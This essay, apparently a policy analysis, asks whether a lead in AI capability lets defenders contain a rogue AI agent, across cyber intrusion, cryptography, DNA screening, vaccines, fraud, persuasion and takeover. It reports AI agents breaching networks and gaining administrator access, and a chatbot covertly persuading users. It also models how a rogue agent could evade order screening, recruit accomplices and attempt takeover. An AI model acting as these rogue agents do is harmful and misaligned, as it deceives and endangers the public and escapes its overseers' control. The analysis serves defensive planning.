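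Murphy and Stone describe how AI will help defenders too. It could keep an up-to-date list of a company's machines and software, which would probably have revealed the server that Equifax forgot. It could also review code before release and detect an intruder's traffic. They expect defenders to win at detection in the end, because defenders control the network and an intruder eventually has to act on it.

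They doubt that trailing-edge organisations will get much of this soon. Most of the code in use has already been written, every company's network is different, and large IT projects are slow and expensive. They also say that AI struggles much more with reworking old code than with writing new code, but they were judging the models of 2025, so this is probably out of date. The other obstacles seem likely to last longer. A hospital with a better model still needs staff to supervise it, and permission to restart a system that the wards are using. Martin reports that in September 2026 Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still warning that defenders couldn't use AI as freely as attackers could.

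I think automatic updates are a stronger reply to Murphy and Stone than anything AI does inside the company. If a maker can push a repair to every machine that runs its software, the owners don't have to do anything, and installing repairs becomes much more like a best-shot task. Murphy and Stone accept that trailing-edge companies gain when their suppliers patch quickly. But automatic updates don't cover software that a company wrote for itself, equipment whose maker has stopped supporting it, or machines whose owners have turned updates off because an unplanned restart could stop a production line. These are often the machines that were already hardest to repair. Much of the harm from a breach falls on customers and other outsiders, so the owners of these machines may have little reason to hurry unless the law makes them liable.

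### How strong the weakest network would have to be

Defenders can keep a rogue agent out everywhere only if even the worst-guarded network can withstand it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, gives some idea of how demanding that is. It describes a test in which three OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network called Zero Energy, AISI's hardest so far.

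Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no weak path built in for the models to find.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
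| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its test networks before. At the median price, $100,000 would pay for about 600 such attacks.

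Several conditions made the models' job easier. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI therefore says the results don't show what the public versions would do. For rogue agents, though, the versions without safeguards may be the relevant ones, since OpenAI had also reduced refusals in the models that attacked Hugging Face in July. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed in a company that watches its network closely, although the attackers at Equifax went unnoticed for 76 days.

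In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. By November, two models were getting through a much better defended network on every attempt.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and it was among the models behind the July attack, so a network as good as Zero Energy might have kept out an agent of roughly that strength. Its owner would have been safe for a few months, then become vulnerable without doing anything wrong. Murphy and Stone foresaw this problem for trailing-edge organisations. Catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough for these organisations, because attackers will have improved by then.

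Some protection does seem strong enough to stop a model like GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware, and its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and zero on Elite. (The model did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.) A small firm is unlikely to have protection that strong.

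KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours. Reducing exposure removes routes of attack instead of defending them, and an organisation can do it without any AI. Patching within hours is much harder. About two thirds of the businesses in the UK survey didn't even have a policy of patching within two weeks.

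### Flaws that nobody exploits

Most of these weaknesses may never lead to an attack. Murphy and Stone say there are more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit, and in September 2026 Martin noted that the record number of patches hadn't come with a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of them used new weaknesses. The AI models that reached real systems during that summer's tests also mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

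If attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, a slow repair is often harmless, but the risk grows with the number of flaws an owner leaves unpatched. Suppose attackers use 1% of all flaws, picked at random. The chance that they use none of an owner's unpatched flaws is 99% if there is one, about 61% if there are 50, and about 5% if there are 300.

Defenders who know which flaws attackers are using can do better than patching at random. They could fix those flaws first, which are 1% of the total, and leave most of the rest for later. This works as long as the warning arrives before the attack, so it works less well against agents that try the same flaw on thousands of networks at once.

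The reason the share is low also matters. Many flaws are hard to use or give access to nothing of value, and cheaper attackers won't change that. But if attackers have ignored the others for lack of time, AI agents could exploit them. The rise in attacks on old weaknesses fits Murphy and Stone's view that labour was the limit, though a few months of reports from one country are too little evidence to settle the question. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that "tech on the cheap" had left UK organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. Those organisations would gain more from installing repairs that already exist than from the discovery of new flaws.

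### Replacing cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check who they are communicating with. Its security rests on mathematical problems that attackers can't solve in a reasonable time. If somebody finds a shortcut while an algorithm is still a proposal, the designers can withdraw the algorithm and users don't have to do anything, much as with the SQLite flaw, but if the algorithm is already in use, everybody who relies on it has to replace it.

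On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of models they hadn't yet released had led each company to weaknesses in cryptographic methods now in use online. These are mathematical weaknesses, not programming mistakes, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

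Defenders already have a replacement in the *post-quantum* standards, newer algorithms that the US standards agency NIST adopted to withstand future quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect these standards. The best-shot part of the work is therefore largely complete, but everyone still has to migrate to the new standards.

Migration lets defenders repair a weakness while keeping it secret, which an ordinary software patch usually does not. Owners can switch to the new algorithms without learning what is wrong with the old ones, and nobody can work out the weakness by studying the repair. The formula for the head start then reduces to $t_{\text{find}}$, which a frontier lead can lengthen.

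We don't know how long $t_{\text{find}}$ is. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third could do so soon. However, we can't tell from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. Other researchers can also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, and the companies point out that American labs aren't the only ones doing research.

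The head start might be close to zero against a rogue agent inside one of these companies. The models that found the weaknesses are among the most capable, and one that went rogue could presumably find the same weaknesses again. An agent might also read the researchers' notes. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own computing clusters in July. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

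Migration timetables vary widely. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought theirs forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. In a 2026 statement, the NSA advised operators of sensitive US government systems to accelerate their migration immediately. The NCSC kept its existing deadline, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). If rogue agents could use the weaknesses by the end of 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI would have been ready for about six months, while an organisation that finished on the NCSC's deadline would be exposed for three years.

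The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get the improvement without doing anything.

That 70% is a share of traffic, much of which a few very large services carry. The remaining 30% could include a much larger share of organisations, including many with the old equipment that Murphy and Stone describe. Both ends of a connection also need to support the new algorithms. A bank that has migrated may still have to accept the old ones from a customer's ten-year-old payment terminal, and until the bank refuses them, that connection is only as secure as the terminal.

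## Screening DNA orders and containing outbreaks

Public health has the same gap between finding a remedy and getting it to everyone. One laboratory can design a vaccine for the whole world, but somebody still has to make billions of doses and persuade people to take them. A pandemic is also the physical disaster people mention most often when discussing dangerous AI. A rogue agent might try to cause one itself, or help a person who wanted to. Most research on this danger concerns people who use AI, so applying it to agents that act on their own takes some judgement.

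*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides biological defence into prevention, detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience. Detection is close to best-shot, because the first laboratory to recognise a new disease can warn every country, as long as it receives patient samples and nobody suppresses the news. Prevention and response are harder to classify.

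### Who has to check orders

Companies make synthetic DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Researchers use it to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous pathogen. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports a comparison of more than 200 points where defenders could intervene, in which synthetic DNA ranked as the most promising. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wrote the paper.

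A supplier that screens orders checks what the customer wants and who the customer is. It can refuse a suspicious order and report it to the authorities.

For most of the past two decades, screening DNA orders was voluntary. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it let suppliers vouch for themselves. The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, suppliers to these researchers must use screening software that the standards agency NIST has verified, check their customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NIST will also test suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes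 full effect in October 2027.

It doesn't bind privately funded buyers or the suppliers that serve only them. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter asking for such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

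Britain has had detailed screening guidance since October 2024, but following it is voluntary. The European Commission has proposed a law that would require every company selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. They also argue that US rules can reach well beyond the United States, because foreign suppliers must meet them to sell to American customers. They estimate that a rule for the whole US market could cover roughly half of the world's orders.

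### What tests have found

IFP describes several tests in which researchers placed orders to see whether suppliers would block the orders. Unpublished studies from 2023 and 2024 found that screening was inadequate across the industry, and that some suppliers who said they screened did it badly. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, though experts argued fiercely about its methods. The new US policy hasn't had time to change much.

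The screening software has done better. Researchers reported in 2025 that AI design tools could disguise sequences so that the software missed them, and developers updated their products. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) then tested four updated products against disguised sequences. Two were already robust, and further upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still considers new methods urgent because AI design tools will keep improving.

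Writing this software is largely a best-shot task, since one good product can serve every supplier and free ones already exist. Getting every supplier to use it is a different problem, because a supplier pays for the checks while almost all the benefit goes to other people. The checks on customers cost the most. A study cited by IFP put them at \$1.18 per customer with AI and \$14.04 with a human reviewer. Even at the lower price, a supplier with no duty to screen may not want to pay.

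### What one careless supplier undoes

An attacker can choose a supplier, so the share of DNA suppliers that screen may matter more than the share of orders screened. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites experts' estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. A few large suppliers fill many of the orders, so the share of suppliers that don't screen could be higher. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it.

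IFP rejects the weakest-link argument that if one DNA supplier doesn't screen orders, the others' screening is useless because the attacker will go to that supplier. An attacker may not know which supplier doesn't screen, and a wrong guess could lead to a police investigation.

A simplified version of IFP's model shows when each side is right. Let $c$ be the share of suppliers that screen, and $e$ the chance that a supplier who screens stops a dangerous order. Let $r$ be the chance that a failed attempt is the attacker's last, because the police step in or the attacker gives up. If the attacker chooses a supplier at random each time, the chance of eventually getting the order is

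$$P = \frac{1-ce}{1-ce(1-r)}.$$

The table sets $e$ at 0.9.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Attacker can't tell who screens, $r = 0.5$ | Attacker can't tell who screens, $r = 0.1$ | Attacker knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% | 100% |

If the attacker knows who doesn't screen, screening is a pure weakest-link defence, and only full coverage helps. If the attacker has to guess, each extra supplier that screens reduces the danger more than the one before. In IFP's fuller model, too, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP proposes a target of more than 80% of suppliers. The United States, China and the EU have about 70% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, so rules binding only those companies would fall a little short.

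IFP supports its case with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. But car thieves usually steal many cars. If 2% of cars carry a transmitter, a thief who steals 100 at random has an 87% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter. An attacker who needs only a few successful orders runs much less risk, so the comparison makes low coverage look more effective than it is.

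A rogue agent might also be harder to deter than a human attacker. It doesn't fear prison, and it might try again after a blocked order, which would bring it closer to the column with $r = 0.1$. But any people working for it could still go to prison, and a reported order could alert hunters who didn't know the agent existed. Records that let investigators connect one attempt to another may therefore be as useful against an agent as the refusals.

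IFP advises against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, since attackers could use them too. This advice is hard to reconcile with certification, because researchers need to know where they may buy. A law requiring every supplier to screen would ease this conflict, though some might not comply.

### Laboratories and people

Turning ordered DNA into a pathogen takes equipment, skilled laboratory work and people willing to do it. The supplier's checks and whatever safeguards apply to laboratories and their staff are therefore successive layers on the same route, and a dangerous plan has to get past both.

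Let $s_i$ be the strength of screening at supplier $i$, and $l_j$ the strength of the safeguards at laboratory $j$. If an attacker can combine any supplier with any laboratory, the strength of the defence is

$$S = \max\left(\min_i s_i,\ \min_j l_j\right).$$

Suppose the weakest supplier has strength 8 and the weakest laboratory has strength 5, so the defence scores 8. If a supplier with no screening then opens, the other suppliers' screening no longer helps, and the score falls to the laboratories' 5. The weakest-link argument therefore holds for the screening layer, at least when attackers can find that supplier, but not for the whole route.

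This is reassuring only to the extent that laboratory work is difficult, and AI may be making it easier. IFP describes a trial, partly funded by Sentinel Bio, in which 153 people new to biology did laboratory work for eight weeks. Those with access to AI models from mid-2025 did not do substantially better on the full set of tasks, although they did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. The authors bet that this would probably be the last such trial to find no substantial effect. Models have improved much since then, so the result is weak evidence of what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

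The laboratory layer is also only as strong as its weakest laboratory, because an attacker would look for the one with the fewest checks. Some laboratories run experiments for customers who never visit, and IFP wants them to adopt checks like those of DNA suppliers. An agent that was good at deceiving or recruiting people might get past both suppliers and laboratories in the same way, in which case the two layers would offer little more protection than one.

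Some routes to an outbreak also bypass DNA suppliers, and natural outbreaks don't involve them at all. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening only one tool among many and wanted more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. Those measures help wherever a disease comes from, so they act as a layer of defence on every route, which is the most valuable kind of layer under the earlier formulas.

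### Designing a vaccine and getting it to people

Vaccine and drug design are best-shot tasks. If ten teams try and one produces an excellent vaccine, everyone can use it, and the nine failures cost only money. Better AI in a few leading laboratories could therefore help people everywhere, including in countries that do no vaccine research.

Vaccine design is already fast, though. Moderna settled on the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after trials showed it was safe and effective. An AI that designed it in an hour would have saved a few days out of eleven months. AI could save more time by predicting which designs will fail, or by producing vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak.

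Manufacturing is closer to total effort, because doses from different factories add up. Delivery depends on clinics, refrigeration, money and trust in each country. IFP points out that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, but low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

Uptake limits what a better vaccine can achieve. Epidemiologists write $R_0$ for the number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If a fraction $v$ of people take a vaccine that blocks infection with probability $e_v$, each case infects on average

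$$R = R_0(1 - v e_v)$$

others, and the outbreak shrinks if $R$ is below 1. Take a disease with an $R_0$ of 5. If 60% of people take the vaccine, $R$ is 2.9 when the vaccine is 70% effective and 2 when it is perfect. No improvement in the vaccine can stop the outbreak at that level of uptake. If 90% of people take a vaccine that is 90% effective, $R$ falls to 0.95. The best laboratory can raise $e_v$ for the whole world, but $v$ depends on millions of separate decisions.

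The formula assumes that people mix evenly. If people mostly meet others in their own community, a town with 50% vaccine uptake can have a large outbreak even in a country that averages 90%. Neighbouring towns are still much safer than they would be without their own vaccinations. This makes uptake weaker-link, in Arce and Sandler's sense.

Countries can also protect themselves separately, as Brooks's worried islander did by building an inner dyke. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and kept COVID-19 largely under control until most adults had been able to get a vaccine. An island with few land-based supply routes is unusually well placed to do this, and the closure separated families for a long time. But New Zealand's experience shows that a country's ability to contain a disease within its borders need not depend on the worst-run health service in the world.

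### Smallpox

Eradicating a disease depends on the worst-run health service, because a disease that survives in one country can spread again to the rest. The economist Scott Barrett has analysed the successful campaign against smallpox as a weakest-link problem.

The best-shot part of defeating smallpox was developing a vaccine, and the weakest-link part was eliminating the disease in every country. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796. Rich countries eventually used vaccination to eliminate smallpox at home, but they had to keep vaccinating in case travellers brought it back. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, and the last person to catch the disease naturally fell ill in Somalia in 1977, 181 years after Jenner's test.

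Barrett's analysis turns on what each country gains. Let country $i$ pay $k_i$ to eliminate smallpox at home and gain $b_i$ once the disease has gone everywhere. If all the others eliminate it, country $i$ gains by doing the same as long as

$$b_i > k_i.$$

If one other country is certain to fail, country $i$ can't get $b_i$ however much it spends, so each government's willingness to act depends on its confidence in the others. A country with $k_i$ greater than $b_i$ would prevent everyone from succeeding, but the others can pay the difference, and they benefit from doing so if the total gain exceeds the total cost. For smallpox, the gain far exceeded the cost. The campaign cost about \$300 million, roughly a third from international sources, and afterwards every country could stop vaccinating.

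Biology also made the campaign easier. Smallpox had no animal host, and its rash made cases easy to recognise. One dose of vaccine gave long protection, and the freeze-dried form survived in hot countries without refrigeration. Health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it instead of having to reach everyone. The campaign against polio, which began in 1988, has taken far longer, partly because most infected people have no symptoms.

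Somalia was the weakest link, but the campaign succeeded there without an excellent health service because outsiders brought money, vaccine and trained staff. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the work during the Cold War. A strong leader can therefore complete a weakest-link task if it has access to the weakest places and a reason to pay.

The eradication of smallpox is less reassuring about a pathogen that someone releases on purpose. The intensified campaign took a decade, which is far too slow for a fast-moving pandemic, and nobody was trying to bring smallpox back. If a rogue agent could release a disease again, eradicating it once would not end the danger. Defenders would also have to find the agent or block its routes to another release.

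### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

Some evidence suggests that AI could favour attackers in biology, at least for a while. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than a finding that they would help. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has built a biological weapon with synthetic DNA, but almost all of that record predates capable AI agents.

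IFP expects a dangerous period in which the ability to cause an outbreak spreads faster than the defences against one. An attacker needs only one success, while defenders have to protect billions of people, many of whom they can't reach quickly. IFP thinks that in the longer run, vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment could remove most of the danger. It isn't clear how long the dangerous period would last or how far better AI could shorten it.

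A frontier lead can help defenders through that period if the strongest models refuse to assist attackers and weaker ones aren't capable of helping. But this protection is weakest-link across all sufficiently capable models, because an attacker needs only one that will help, so it lasts only until a model without effective safeguards catches up. AISI's measurements put open-weight models less than a year behind the frontier, though the gap in biology could be wider or narrower. A lead of less than a year would be short compared with the years that IFP expects defenders to need to develop and distribute countermeasures.

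## Fraud and manipulation of many people, and the recruitment of one

An attacker who wants to start a pandemic needs only one success, but each successful scam takes only one victim's money. If a rogue agent ran scams, the total loss would therefore grow with the number of people it reached and fall with each person defenders protected.

This makes fraud close to a total-effort problem, because every defender's contribution counts in proportion to its size. Suppose an agent tries to defraud $N$ people. Each attempt on an unprotected person succeeds with probability $q$ and takes an amount $g$. If filters cover a share $c$ of people and stop a share $s$ of the attempts on them, the expected loss is

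$$L = Nqg\,(1 - cs).$$

Filters that cover 80% of people and stop 90% of attempts against them cut losses by 72%. Making those filters perfect would raise the reduction to 80%, while extending them to everyone would raise it to 90%. A frontier lead mainly improves $s$, the share of attempts the filters stop, so its benefit is proportional to the share of people they cover.

The formula assumes that the agent doesn't redirect its attempts toward people without filters. An agent that could make only a fixed number of attempts, and could tell who had filters, would target only the unprotected 20%. The filters would then prevent no fraud until the agent ran out of unprotected people. But an agent that can easily contact everybody has no reason to choose, so the formula may fit AI-run fraud better than fraud by people with limited time.

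### Fraud figures

Official figures on AI-enabled fraud mostly cover criminals who use AI, and they don't separate agents acting on their own. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 22,364 complaints linked to AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime. This may be an undercount, since victims can only report AI that they notice. Investment scams with a reported link to AI accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams. The FBI takes this gap as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved, although some of the other scams may not have used it.

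INTERPOL (2026) says AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud, and warns that AI agents can plan and carry out whole campaigns. Total losses are uncertain. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* quotes INTERPOL as cautioning that this 2025 figure is "one estimate" and that many victims never report fraud.

British figures show that filters work against fraud in which a criminal makes the payment, for example with stolen card details. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted fraud of this kind, and losses from it fell by 5% in 2025, to £703 million. But losses from payments that victims were tricked into making themselves rose by 19%, to £576 million.

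Banks find the second kind harder to stop because the real customer is making the payment. Someone who trusts a fake investment firm will probably ignore a warning, and the first payments are often too small to look unusual. Almost every victim has a bank, so coverage is high, but the filters are weak. Better AI could therefore help more here than in the 80% example, if it could recognise the scam or persuade the customer to stop.

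Filters could also act earlier, before the victim trusts the scammer. Two thirds of these scams begin online, and a trial in which UK Finance shared intelligence with a large platform raised detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. (UK Finance represents the banks, which have to reimburse many victims, so it has an interest in getting technology companies to do more.)

The total-effort rule fits less well if the harm comes from what a rogue agent buys with the money. The FBI's AI-related complaints average about $40,000 each, so three average victims would fund more than 600 attacks like those in AISI's Zero Energy test. Filters that cut losses by 72% would force the agent to make about 3.6 times as many attempts to raise the same amount. The filters would save the public a lot of money but might only delay the agent.

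### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The table gives the average change compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

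| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI that had beaten them raised their score to 9.7, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. It lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to writing messages as long and as fast as a human's. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

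Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders gave them false information. A rogue agent might therefore persuade people about as well with invented evidence.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6p, and AI increased it by 21.3p. The money was real, but giving away a pound is much easier than giving away one's savings.

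The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This makes attempts to shift public opinion somewhat less worrying, but a scammer needs to persuade a victim only until the payment goes through.

A model that leads in general ability may not lead by as much in persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models outperformed campaign advertisements overall, but Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

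### Reaching people who didn't ask to be persuaded

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

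Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The covert persuasion changed support for a payment of \$1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the message, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But this explains only part of the difference, because adjusting for it raises the estimated covert effect to 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert messages were also much shorter. Velez and colleagues kept them restrained to avoid suspicion, but users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

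The number of people an agent persuades depends on its reach and skill. If it covertly persuades 1% of 10 million users, it persuades 100,000 people. To persuade as many through open conversations that each have a 21% chance of changing someone's mind, it would need about 5% of the 10 million to agree to talk. Most rogue agents would be strangers writing to people who might not reply. One that controlled a popular chatbot would already have an audience, but outside auditors could detect the change in the chatbot's answers by regularly asking it the same questions. This detection is best-shot, because one good auditor can warn everybody.

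Small shifts can still matter in an election, where the sum of many votes decides a single outcome. If an agent moved 1% of voters from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by two percentage points. That would not change the winner of most elections, but it could in a very close one.

Defenders can use persuasive AI too. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A bank's AI might similarly talk a customer out of paying a scammer, if the customer is willing to listen before sending the money.

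### One accomplice

If the agent needs a single accomplice with access to a laboratory, a server or a weapon, it needs only one person to agree, however many refuse. The outcome therefore depends on the most persuadable person. This makes the defence a weakest-link problem rather than a total-effort one, although the agent may send the same kind of message in both cases.

For example, let the agent write to 50,000 suitable people, each of whom would agree with probability 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one agrees is

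$$1 - 0.9999^{50{,}000} \approx 0.993.$$

The filters from the fraud example would stop 72% of these messages and cut the expected number of recruits from 5 to 1.4. But the chance of at least one recruit would fall only to 75%. Perfect filters for the same 80% of people would reduce it to 63%, and giving the existing filters to everyone would reduce it to 39%.

We can learn little about the most persuadable person from the persuasion experiments, because they measure averages. An average change of 13 points could mean that everybody moved by 13, or that a quarter of people moved by 52 and the rest not at all. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 49 subgroups, but those results are averages too.

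The samples are also too small to reliably include very rare people. If one person in 10,000 would help a rogue agent, a random sample of 6,923 would have an even chance of containing no such person. And the experiments didn't ask people to do anything dangerous. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various human persuaders. One conversation can evidently change some people's answers a good deal, but they risk nothing by changing a survey answer and could go to prison for helping an agent commit a crime.

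The experiments do suggest that AI would be at least as good as a human stranger at recruiting by text, and an agent could approach far more people. It could also pay, deceive or threaten them instead of changing their minds. Criminals can evidently find helpers for some illegal jobs. According to UK Finance's data, the authorities and banks disrupted 12,438 "money mules", who let criminals move money through their accounts, in 2025. An agent might not need an accomplice if it could get hired. The FBI describes applicants who use fake voices in online job interviews, generally to gain access to private computer networks.

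### What the accomplice still has to do

A willing accomplice must also have access, stay undetected and succeed at the task. If the probabilities of these steps are 10%, 50% and 20%, each given that the earlier steps went well, only one willing person in a hundred would complete the plan. These steps are layers of defence on this route, along with safeguards such as those at laboratories.

Each approach also risks exposing the agent. Let each person agree with probability $a$ or report the approach with probability $b$, and otherwise ignore it. If the agent approaches people one at a time and the first report ends the attempt, the chance that it finds a recruit first is

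$$\frac{a}{a+b},$$

as long as it has enough people to approach. If one person in 1,000 would agree and 50 would report it, the chance is about 2%. If investigators act on only one report in ten, it rises to about 17%. Better AI could help them recognise that strange messages to several laboratories came from the same agent. But the agent could approach everyone at once, or begin with harmless requests that nobody would think to report.

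A *two-person rule* stops anyone from carrying out a dangerous action alone. If a facility has 1,000 staff, each of whom would help the agent with probability 1 in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one would. If the staff work in 500 fixed pairs and both members must cooperate, the chance that any pair would help falls to about 0.05%. If they change partners and the agent can wait until two willing people work together, the chance rises to about 26%, because any two willing people in the facility are enough.

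These figures assume that the two people decide independently. An accomplice could deceive a colleague into approving something that looked routine, and a busy colleague might approve it without checking. The second person would then add almost no protection.

Filters can more easily cover everyone with access when those people are a small, known group. An employer can screen messages to all of their work accounts, though probably not to their personal phones. But the agent can choose which employer to target. If it only wanted a server, it could look for a small company whose one administrator needs nobody else's approval. It would probably find far fewer places where one person acting alone could give it a weapon.

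## Whether stronger aligned AI could stop a takeover attempt

A rogue agent could steal money or recruit an accomplice as a step towards a *takeover*, in which it gains lasting control over humanity. A frontier lead would matter most here if *aligned AI*, meaning AI systems that do what the people responsible for them intend, could defeat any agent that attempted one. Optimists expect the stronger side to win. Pessimists think the agent could choose a form of attack that the defenders' greater strength would do little to stop.

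### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in a January 2024 interview that smarter, good AIs would take down any badly behaved one, much as police or armies do. He also wanted developers to share the technology as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and the "bad guys" would always trail behind.

The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs wouldn't have if everyone could download powerful models. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. That is a fair point about ordinary crime, which police can handle without being the only people with guns. But police often arrive after the crime, and nobody could arrest an agent that had already taken over.

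Openly releasing the best model would also eliminate the defenders' lead in capability, because a rogue agent could run the same model. The defenders would then need more computers, money and people to win.

LeCun has not changed his mind since the intrusions of 2026, which he called totally preventable and blamed on poor oversight and "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test agents (Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul that October, he argued that AI improves gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear and rule humanity (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Gradual progress would help defenders, because they would meet each new ability in a weaker form first.

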